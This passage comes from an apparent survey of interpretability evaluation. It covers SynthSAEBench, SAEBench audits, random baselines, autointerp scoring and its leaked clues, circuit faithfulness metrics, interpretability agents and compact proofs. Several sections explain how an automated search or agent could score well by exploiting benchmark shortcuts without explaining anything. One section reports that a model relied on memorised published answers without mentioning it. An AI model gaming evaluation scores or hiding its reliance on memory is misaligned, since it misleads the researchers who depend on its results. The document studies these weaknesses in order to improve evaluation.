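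Agreement is harder to reach here because the choice between equally good explanations can matter. Any correct method with 48 multiplications gives the right product, but two equally good circuits can lead people to expect different things, as when one places a behaviour in the early layers and another in the late ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if explanations serve a practical purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network, but different purposes can produce different rankings. In the XOR network, a circuit with one hidden unit is best for someone who wants the smallest working copy of the behaviour, while disabling the behaviour requires the circuit with both units.

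## Benchmark scores for feature dictionaries, tested where the answer is known

Researchers can decide beforehand which of many valid decompositions is right by building that structure into a test system. A program can then score every attempt against the known answer. Such a planted answer is the closest thing interpretability has to a crisp verifier. It also lets researchers check the scores they use on real language models, where nobody knows the answer.

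### 16,384 known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted an answer for SAEs. Their standard test, SynthSAEBench-16k, contains no neural network. A program makes up activations, each a list of 768 numbers, by adding together a few of 16,384 fixed directions:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b.

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the planted directions, c₁, c₂ and so on are their strengths, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero, and on average 34 features are active at once.

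The features have several properties that researchers expect of real ones. A few are common and most are rare, with rates ranging from 40% to 0.05% of activations. Their directions overlap, because at most 768 could be at right angles to one another. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" would depend on "dog", and it is never active at the same time as a sibling. Some features also tend to occur together.

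The SAE trains on the activations without access to the planted directions. Two scores then measure how well its latents match the planted features. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares their directions. A program pairs latents with planted features, using each at most once, to maximize total similarity. The MCC is the average cosine similarity over these pairs.

The second score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it and measures how well the times the latent is active match the times the feature is present. Suppose a latent is active 100 times, 80 of them when its feature is present, and the feature is present 160 times in all. The latent's precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5, so F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

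Both scores are computed automatically on a graded scale, and they hardly change when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. Training an SAE of the recommended size, with 4,096 latents, takes 15 to 20 minutes on one AI chip, so a search could try many SAEs.

None of the five SAE designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested fully recovered the known features. The best F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to rebuild activations from the first few latents alone as well as from the full dictionary. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect those features.

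Reconstruction error was a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1. A search that minimised reconstruction error would have picked this design. When the team squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, making them overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well. They seem to have exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

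*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler artificial test, with 3,200 independent features planted in 100 dimensions. It gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 features with a similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

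The two teams rank the designs differently even when they use the same planted answer. Matryoshka SAEs came first of five designs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on SynthSAEBench, but last of four when Korznikov and colleagues also ran it, using settings from their own test. The teams used different measures of similarity and only some of the same designs, but the training settings probably matter too. A planted answer therefore lets researchers score a particular trained SAE precisely, but it may not show which design to prefer.

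### Planted answers inside networks

Because SynthSAEBench has no network, it can't show whether changing a latent changes any behaviour. Other tests build a known answer into a working network. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so researchers know which part carries out each step. But these weights look unlike those produced by training. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, is more realistic because its networks are trained to follow a known circuit. Both are better suited to testing methods for finding circuits than to testing SAEs.

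For networks trained on Othello or chess games, the answer is only partly known. Researchers don't build the features into these networks, but they know the position of every piece and can check whether latents track facts such as "there is a knight on f3". The test assumes that the network represents the board in terms of such facts.

There may also be valid explanations other than the planted one. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two different algorithms in one XOR network. A benchmark that had planted one of those algorithms would have marked the other as wrong.

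### Six scores for real language models

For SAEs trained on real language models, researchers mostly use SAEBench, a suite of automatic tests. These are its main measures of quality:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents that best indicate a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone.
- Sae-probes does the same with 113 datasets instead of 5, and tunes the classifier more carefully.
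- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for instance with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when a program switches off the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than those for other professions.
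- Autointerp asks a language model to describe a latent, then tests whether a second model can use the description to predict when the latent is active.
- RAVEL alters latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

All six are substitute evaluators. In May 2026 Chanin audited them in three ways.

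He first ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores is noise. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be reliable when each SAE is tested once.

| Score | Average | Noise, as a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
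| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, change in the target fact | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

One SAE could score nearly twice as high as another on TPP with 50 latents just by luck. The noise was worse at the standard setting of 10 latents, where it was 39%.

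A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k and compared their MCC with their scores on artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so he could not check them this way.

Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was 0.49 on tasks that involved detecting a single planted feature and 0.87 on tasks that involved detecting a combination of them. But on the single-feature tasks, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A researcher could therefore use sparse probing to reject a bad SAE, but would struggle to use it to choose between good ones.

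At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). The correlation rose to 0.42 on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, where a good score should have had none. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500, so a search that maximized SCR with 500 latents would tend to select worse SAEs. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by giving it the planted directions and their exact strengths. Even with 10 latents, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

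In the third part of the audit, Chanin scored four SAEs of two designs for a real model, Gemma-2-2B, at 28 points during their training on 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). SCR and TPP with 500 latents both fell as training went on. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting. A fault in the scores is the more likely explanation, because they also did badly against the planted answer, but more training could make an SAE worse in one respect while improving it in others.

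Chanin then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, training each from three seeds. Differences between the variants clearly exceeded random variation on only seven of 34 scores. Three of those seven measure reconstruction, one is the share of latents that are ever active, and the others are sae-probes with 1 and 5 latents and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The average rank correlation between scores was also lower for these four similar SAEs, at 0.08, than for the four very different ones, at 0.44.

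This is a serious problem for automated search, which usually advances by small improvements. AlphaEvolve's verifier could distinguish an arrangement of 593 spheres from one of 592 every time. Most SAEBench scores don't reliably differ between an SAE and a slightly better one. The clearest exceptions include the reconstruction measures on which matching pursuit SAEs scored best without learning the features.

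Chanin judges sae-probes the most reliable of the tests, crediting its many datasets and careful tuning, but it tests only the encoder, the half of an SAE that determines when each latent is active. When Chanin shuffled the directions in the decoder, the other half, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the autointerp score at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A search would therefore need at least two of these scores, one for the encoder and one for the decoder.

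### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

Another check on a score is to apply it where there should be little or nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, the autointerp and reconstruction scores were similar for the trained and random models. Autointerp scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

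The random models' high scores can come from accurate descriptions. A random network still starts from the same vector each time a given word appears, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to that word, and a language model can describe the latent accurately. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent, which autointerp scores alone don't reflect. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

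Some tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues did so by measuring consistency between seeds. Heap and colleagues found that the gap in autointerp scores between trained and random networks was larger for their smallest models. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A frozen encoder keeps random weights and learns only its thresholds. The rest of the SAE trains as usual. These are the results for one design, BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

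| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On autointerp, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, so good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

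The word "match" is too strong. The frozen decoder came closest to full training on probing and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on editing, but neither did well on both. Across three layers of two language models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on reconstruction.

The baselines are also only partly random, because training still shapes much of each SAE. Sparse probing and autointerp don't use the decoder, so they could not have shown that it was random, and the trained encoder may account for their scores. A soft-frozen direction can also move during training. If it keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, it can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers that 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.728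 to 0.681, so this freedom to move isn't the whole explanation.

Chanin's audit included an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained one. It scored well below the trained SAE on all six tests, for example 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL. The tests can therefore detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they are poor at distinguishing a good SAE from a partly random one. On single-latent probing, the SAE with a frozen decoder trailed the fully trained one by 0.029, less than the 0.035 Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison of two single runs.

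### Scoring against human labels

Human labels can provide some of the correct answers for real networks. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) scored SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, against attributes that people had marked in the images, such as whether a bird has a striped belly.

An SAE may divide one attribute among several latents, so the method matches each attribute with a group of latents. It adds latents one at a time for as long as F1 improves, and it counts the group as active when any member is active. Suppose 20 images show a striped belly. A latent that is active on 12 of them and on no other images has an F1 of 0.75. Adding a second latent that is active on another 6, and on one image without a striped belly, raises the F1 to 0.92. Larger dictionaries produce more matches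 by chance, so the final score subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A group could still match the label for the wrong reason, for instance by responding to a background that usually appears with striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from plain to striped, the "striped" group should switch on and the "plain" group should switch off. A second score measures how often both groups respond correctly.

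In the team's sanity checks, only these two scores reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to single changes, and Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. A search that used only the label-matching score would probably have chosen a dictionary that was too large.

Like the probes for human concepts in AlphaZero, this approach gives no credit for a concept nobody has labelled. It also reflects a view of what a good unit is. The scores don't depend on how strongly a latent is active, and Klotz and colleagues deliberately count it as a fault if a latent's different strengths correspond to different concepts.

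### What a planted answer takes for granted

Planting an answer involves a similar choice, which is easier to miss because the score looks objective. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, suppose a benchmark's author plants six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, and makes every activation by adding a colour to a shape. The factored dictionary, which has those six latents, gets an MCC of 1. The combined dictionary has nine latents, such as "red square", each pointing halfway between a colour and a shape. Its best matches all have a similarity of 0.71, so its MCC is 0.71.

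A second author plants nine directions, one for each pairing, and makes every activation by switching on one of them at strength √2. The red direction plus the square direction equals the "red square" direction at strength √2, so this benchmark produces the same activations as the first, with the same frequencies.

| | Six planted directions | Nine planted directions |
|---|---|---|
| MCC of the factored dictionary | 1 | 0.71 |
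| MCC of the combined dictionary | 0.71 | 1 |

The scores are reversed although the data are identical. Each benchmark measures how closely a dictionary's units match the ones the benchmark's author assumed, but not whether that assumption is correct.

A new kind of unit would face a bigger obstacle, because MCC can only score methods that produce directions in activation space. If an agent searching against this benchmark had invented weight components, it would have had nothing to submit, since a weight component is a matrix and SynthSAEBench has no weights to decompose. A method that found curved features would do little better, because the benchmark contains only straight ones.

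Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test". SAEs assume that features are directions, and the benchmark makes this true by construction, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reason to use the benchmark as a filter for SAEs. The benchmark would help an agent refine them, but it would also reject a better unit of another kind.

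Even for SAEs, the result can depend on properties of the artificial data that nobody knows how to set. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they can't tell how many features a language model has, or how strongly these overlap and occur together. Matryoshka SAEs usually had the best MCC in their experiments, but the oldest design, which penalises activity, scored higher when the features' strengths varied more. In Chanin's audit, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the artificial data, although each of the new versions had only five trained SAEs.

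Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial data on rival assumptions and checking which version makes SAEs behave as they do on language models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several known patterns, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well at probing despite reconstructing poorly. This approach could provide evidence against an assumption that produces the wrong patterns. But it could not decide between the six directions and the nine, because both produce the same data and SAEs would behave the same way on it.

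Researchers can avoid choosing a unit in advance by planting a behaviour instead, such as a hidden objective or a decision rule. An agent could then use any kind of unit to find the behaviour.

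## Scores for written explanations and for circuits

Researchers can plant a behaviour only in a model they can alter. In an ordinary language model, they can instead test an explanation by using a program to check its predictions. A description of a latent implies when the latent will be active, and a proposed circuit implies that some behaviour doesn't need the rest of the network.

### How an autointerp score works

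1. **Collect.** A program runs a language model on a large body of text and records where the latent is active.
2. **Describe.** A second language model, the explainer, reads some of the most active passages and writes a short description, such as "words for citrus fruit".
3. **Predict.** A third model, the scorer, reads the description and some new passages, and predicts where the latent is active.
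4. **Compare.** The score is the agreement between these predictions and the recorded activity.

In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In detection, the scorer only predicts whether the latent is active in each passage. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in a passage, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. The same procedure could score descriptions of neurons and weight components as well as SAE latents, because neurons also have some degree of activity at each token and weight components have a learned importance there.

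A vague description can score well on a detection test. Suppose a latent is active only on words for citrus fruit, and the test uses ten passages where it is active and ten random ones. The description "citrus fruit" sorts all 20 correctly. The description "food" also fits the ten active passages, so if only one random passage mentions food, it sorts 19 correctly. If the random passages were replaced with ten about other foods, "food" would misclassify all ten and score 50%, no better than guessing.

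*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) avoids this problem by generating the test passages from the description. A language model writes passages that should activate the latent if the description is right, and near misses that should not. Suppose the latent responds to citrus and the description is "food". If only two of ten passages about food mention citrus, the description succeeds on 20% of them. The near misses catch descriptions that are too narrow. If the description were "lemons", a near miss about limes would activate the latent when it shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low. With rates of 0.2 and 1, "food" would score 0.33.

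### Noise and shortcuts

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much of the variation in autointerp scores comes from the procedure. They scored latents from two language models using different SAE designs, and varied the body of text, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. These procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did, on all four scores tested and in both models. For simulation on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

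They also estimated the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between latents. A share below 0.5 counts as poor, and one near or below zero means no detectable consistency. When only the choice of passages changed, the estimated shares ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. On three of the four scores, the ten best latents under one choice of passages overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions affected simulation and detection scores much less, with shares of 0.82 to 0.93, but fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

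Much of this noise cancels out in an average over hundreds of latents. That would explain why SAEBench's average autointerp score barely changed when Chanin repeated the test on one SAE. Comparing two SAEs by the same procedure may therefore be reasonable, but a search that kept the ten best latents out of thousands would mostly select latents that scored well by chance. Averaging doesn't help with comparisons between papers that use different text, because the text changes the average. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four bodies of text. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and at most 267 latents per condition, so their percentages are approximate.

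Some tests also contain clues to the right answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. For 500 GPT-2 latents, the site had cut 17-token passages around the token where the latent was most active, and that token was the middle one in 91.3% of the active passages. The marks therefore nearly always included the middle token in active passages and almost never did in inactive ones.

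A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark, without reading the description or the text, averaged 97.9% across active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had taken the test. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in inactive passages were at random positions, the rule would average 88.0%. Another rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9%.

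OpenAI's public data for simulation scores gives a different clue by listing each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from written explanations.

The language models probably did not use these clues much. They rarely followed the middle-token clue when it pointed to the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such cases per model. A test that Chen planned in advance also did not show that the clue changed the ranking of latents. But a scorer trained on such passages could learn the clue. Chen trained a small network on them without descriptions, and it reached 83% of the score it achieved with descriptions. A search over descriptions could also find the clue. The description "The word in the middle of the passage" does not explain a latent, but a scorer that followed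 it literally would beat the models on Neuronpedia.

Shuffling the descriptions exposes this kind of cheating, because a description that works equally well for every latent scores just as high when paired with the wrong one. Chen cut new passages at random points and scored 49 latents with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contained information about their latents. An automated search could subtract the shuffled score with little extra computation.

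### Leaving out the description

A low autointerp score can mean that a latent has no clear meaning or that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates the two by testing latents without a description. In its intruder detection test, a person or a language model sees five short passages, four that activate the latent to a similar degree and one, the intruder, that doesn't activate it at all. The score is how often the evaluator picks the intruder, so guessing would give 20%.

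The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores ranked the latents similarly (rank correlation 0.85) but tended to be slightly lower. A program could therefore use a language model in place of a person, at least for latents like these.

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if people can tell intuitively when it will be active, even if they can't put its meaning into a few words. This standard would help an agent that found a unit with no name. But the intruder usually comes from unrelated text, so a latent for all food could score as well as a latent for citrus fruit. In the earlier example with colours and shapes, "red" and "red square" would probably both score well, so the test would not show which dictionary is better.

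### Describing a latent by its effects

All these scores test when a latent is active, but not what it does to the model's output. Liu and colleagues test that effect separately. A program amplifies the latent and records which next tokens become more or less likely. For example, a latent that responds to words about cats might make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A language model then judges which of the affected tokens fit a description of the effect.

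The score is calculated by taking the total increase for tokens that fit the description, subtracting any decrease for tokens that fit it, and dividing the result by the total increase for all tokens. For example, if the increases add up to 10, and a description fits tokens that account for 8 of this but also tokens whose scores fell by a total of 3, it scores (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5, which is the pass mark. A description as broad as "adjectives" loses points for every adjective that the latent suppresses.

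For 70.7% of latents with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and their effects, the two descriptions had different meanings. A latent can therefore have an excellent autointerp score while its effect on the model remains unexplained. Liu and colleagues built an agent that revises its descriptions in response to these scores. On 100 latents, it scored 66.7% on effects, against 27.8% for an earlier method. Part of that gap may exist because only the agent could revise its answers using the score on which the methods were compared.

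### What a circuit score depends on

A circuit's faithfulness is how much of a behaviour survives when a researcher replaces the activity outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this formula:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is how far the model scores the right answer above a wrong one. N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the network with the activity of every part replaced. For example, the right way to continue "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom gave a ball to" is "Anna". If the whole network scores "Anna" 4 units above "Tom", the circuit scores it 3 units above, and the fully replaced network scores the two names equally, then f = 0.75.

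Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this number depends heavily on how the researcher replaces the activity. Researchers can choose the replacement value, whether to replace whole parts or single connections, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

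The best-known circuit, for the name-choosing task in GPT-2, had a published faithfulness score of 87%. Other reasonable ways of measuring faithfulness gave scores below 0% or above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit did not match the model on many of them, despite the high average.

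Even when a network is built to run a known program, the program doesn't determine which procedure for testing its circuit is right. Miller and colleagues studied a small Tracr network whose program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections is useful only for carrying the characters' positions. Setting that connection to zero destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. But it seems unnecessary when its activity is replaced with that from another input, because the positions are the same in both inputs and nothing changes.

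Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by the first procedure but tested search methods that used or approximated the second, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the second procedure both to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods found exactly the correct circuit. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

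### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, makes these choices once for everybody. It has four main tasks, four language models and one small network with a planted circuit. Each test input comes with a fixed alternative input that supplies the replacement activity, and researchers submit their results to be scored on private test data. The benchmark also avoids favouring one circuit size. A method has to supply circuits ranging from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and two scores summarise the results:

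- CPR is the average of f over all sizes, so higher is better.
- CMD is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better.

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which one method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the name-choosing task in GPT-2. The two results must come from different circuits, because an average f of 2.43 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. A search would therefore find different circuits depending on which score it used.

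The benchmark's results also suggest that a method can improve its score without finding a known circuit more accurately. One method estimates each connection's importance using either averages or the benchmark's alternative inputs as replacements. The version with alternative inputs had a better CMD on all eleven model-task combinations. But on the planted circuit, the version with averages ranked the connections slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single small network.

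The benchmark's other track compares different kinds of unit on one scale. A researcher specifies a variable, such as which continent a city is on, and each method proposes neurons, latents or other directions that represent it. An interchange intervention on the proposed units then tests whether the output changes as it would if the variable had changed. Distributed alignment search, which is trained to find directions that match the variable, performed best. SAE latents did no better than neurons.

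The comparison measures only how well each unit represents a variable that a person has already chosen. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

### Using published explanations as the answer key

Once researchers have a circuit, they still have to explain what its parts do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) tests whether an agent can do this as well as people. Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses as the answer key. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received each circuit and investigated its parts one at a time, running an average of 14.2 experiments on each. Most of the parts were attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another. The agent then grouped the parts that did the same job, and another language model, GPT-5, matched its descriptions to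 the published ones.

The agent, which designed its own experiments, did fairly well but no better than a one-shot baseline, in which the same model read a fixed set of experimental results and answered immediately. This may be because the scoring covered only final answers, so the agent got no credit for checking whether an explanation held in new situations.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One analysis had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the word or word part just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still fit the sentences used in the original study, but it doesn't describe the head's behaviour in general. An agent that reported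 this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

The models had probably been trained on some of the answers too. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit and describe what each one does. It never mentioned this knowledge while working as the agent, and its answers were still imperfect. To see how much it relied on memory, the team mixed scrambled results into the experimental ones. Accuracy changed little until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory or from recognizing the pattern despite the noise.

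### Swapping heads that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require known correct answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, a program swaps the weights that determine which words each head attends to and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. The distance between the two heads is the average change in the model's next-word probabilities.

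The silhouette score, a standard measure, then shows whether the agent's groups fit these distances. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

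| Grouping | Range of average scores across five circuits |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| One-shot baseline | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Published | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The score clearly separates the published groups from random ones. In four of the five circuits, the agent's and baseline's groupings also tended to score higher when they agreed more closely with the published groups. The exception was the Pythia circuit with the doubtful previous-token head. The comparison can't show whether the new score failed there or the published groups are wrong.

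Swapping tests whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of their job is right. If the agent exchanged the descriptions of two groups, the score would stay the same. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, whatever they do. Conversely, heads in different layers might do the same job but represent information differently, so that swapping them disrupts the model. An agent with access to the distances could score well by grouping the heads by those numbers alone, without explaining anything. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

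### Units that no human has proposed

A score that measures direct agreement with human explanations can't reward finding a new kind of unit. In *Pitfalls*, the judge had to match every description to a published one, so a correct description of a function nobody had noticed would either count as an error or get credit for resembling something else. The answer key also relied on the assumption that attention heads and the network's other standard blocks were the parts to explain.

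Human explanations can still help indirectly, by showing whether another score can be trusted. Haklay and colleagues compared swapping with published groups, and Paulo and Belrose compared a language model's intruder judgements with their own. A researcher could then apply either score to units that nobody has explained, assuming that a score that works for familiar units also works for unfamiliar ones. One reason for caution is that AlphaZero's match with Stockfish's measure of threats got worse as its play improved.

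Intruder detection comes closest of the scores in this section to what an inventive agent would need, because a latent that nobody has named could get full marks. But the evaluator has to recognise the pattern from four short passages, whereas the grandmasters had a chance to study AlphaZero's concepts before their final test. A unit that takes time to understand could therefore fail intruder detection and still be better than the units researchers have now.

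## Scoring by prediction, compression and proof

Some scores measure what someone can do with an explanation, such as prove that the network works or describe its activations in fewer bits. These scores don't depend on what kind of unit the explanation uses, so researchers could in principle use them to compare explanations built from SAE latents, circuits or units that nobody has invented yet.

### Proving that a network works

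In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network. Together they establish a lower bound, b, on the true accuracy, s. The team scores each proof on its tightness, b/s, and its length, estimated by counting arithmetic operations.

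The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. It is perfectly tight, but it is very long and explains nothing. Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network works. From the weights, the team learned that the attention head concentrates on larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38.

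One shortcut is to prove that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. Another is to group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the network copies the most harmful one.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
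| Also groups small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplifies the attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up if the proof's assumptions about the network were true. For brute force, this is 64 outputs, one per possible answer, for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

A proof has to hold for the worst possible values of whatever the explanation leaves out, so it doesn't depend on a choice of replacement values as a circuit's faithfulness score does. A wrong explanation can therefore loosen the bound but can't inflate it. Better explanations also tended to give tighter bounds. Some proofs approximate the attention matrix by its simplest component, and at a given length their bounds were tighter for networks where that approximation was closer.

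But the bounds also depend on skill at writing proofs. Suppose two quantities depend on the same variable, and their values are 0 and 10 in one case and 10 and 0 in the other. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each separately can guarantee only 0. Regrouping such sums raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with roughly the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions.

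The worst-case assumption becomes a serious problem when small errors pass through several steps. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, and the explanation accounts for most of each but leaves a small remainder. Suppose every entry in these remainders is 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry in the product of the four remainders is then a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms of size 0.0001. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about 0.018 in size. A proven bound that ignores the signs must cover the case where all the terms have the same sign, so it is about 3.3, or 181 times the typical size.

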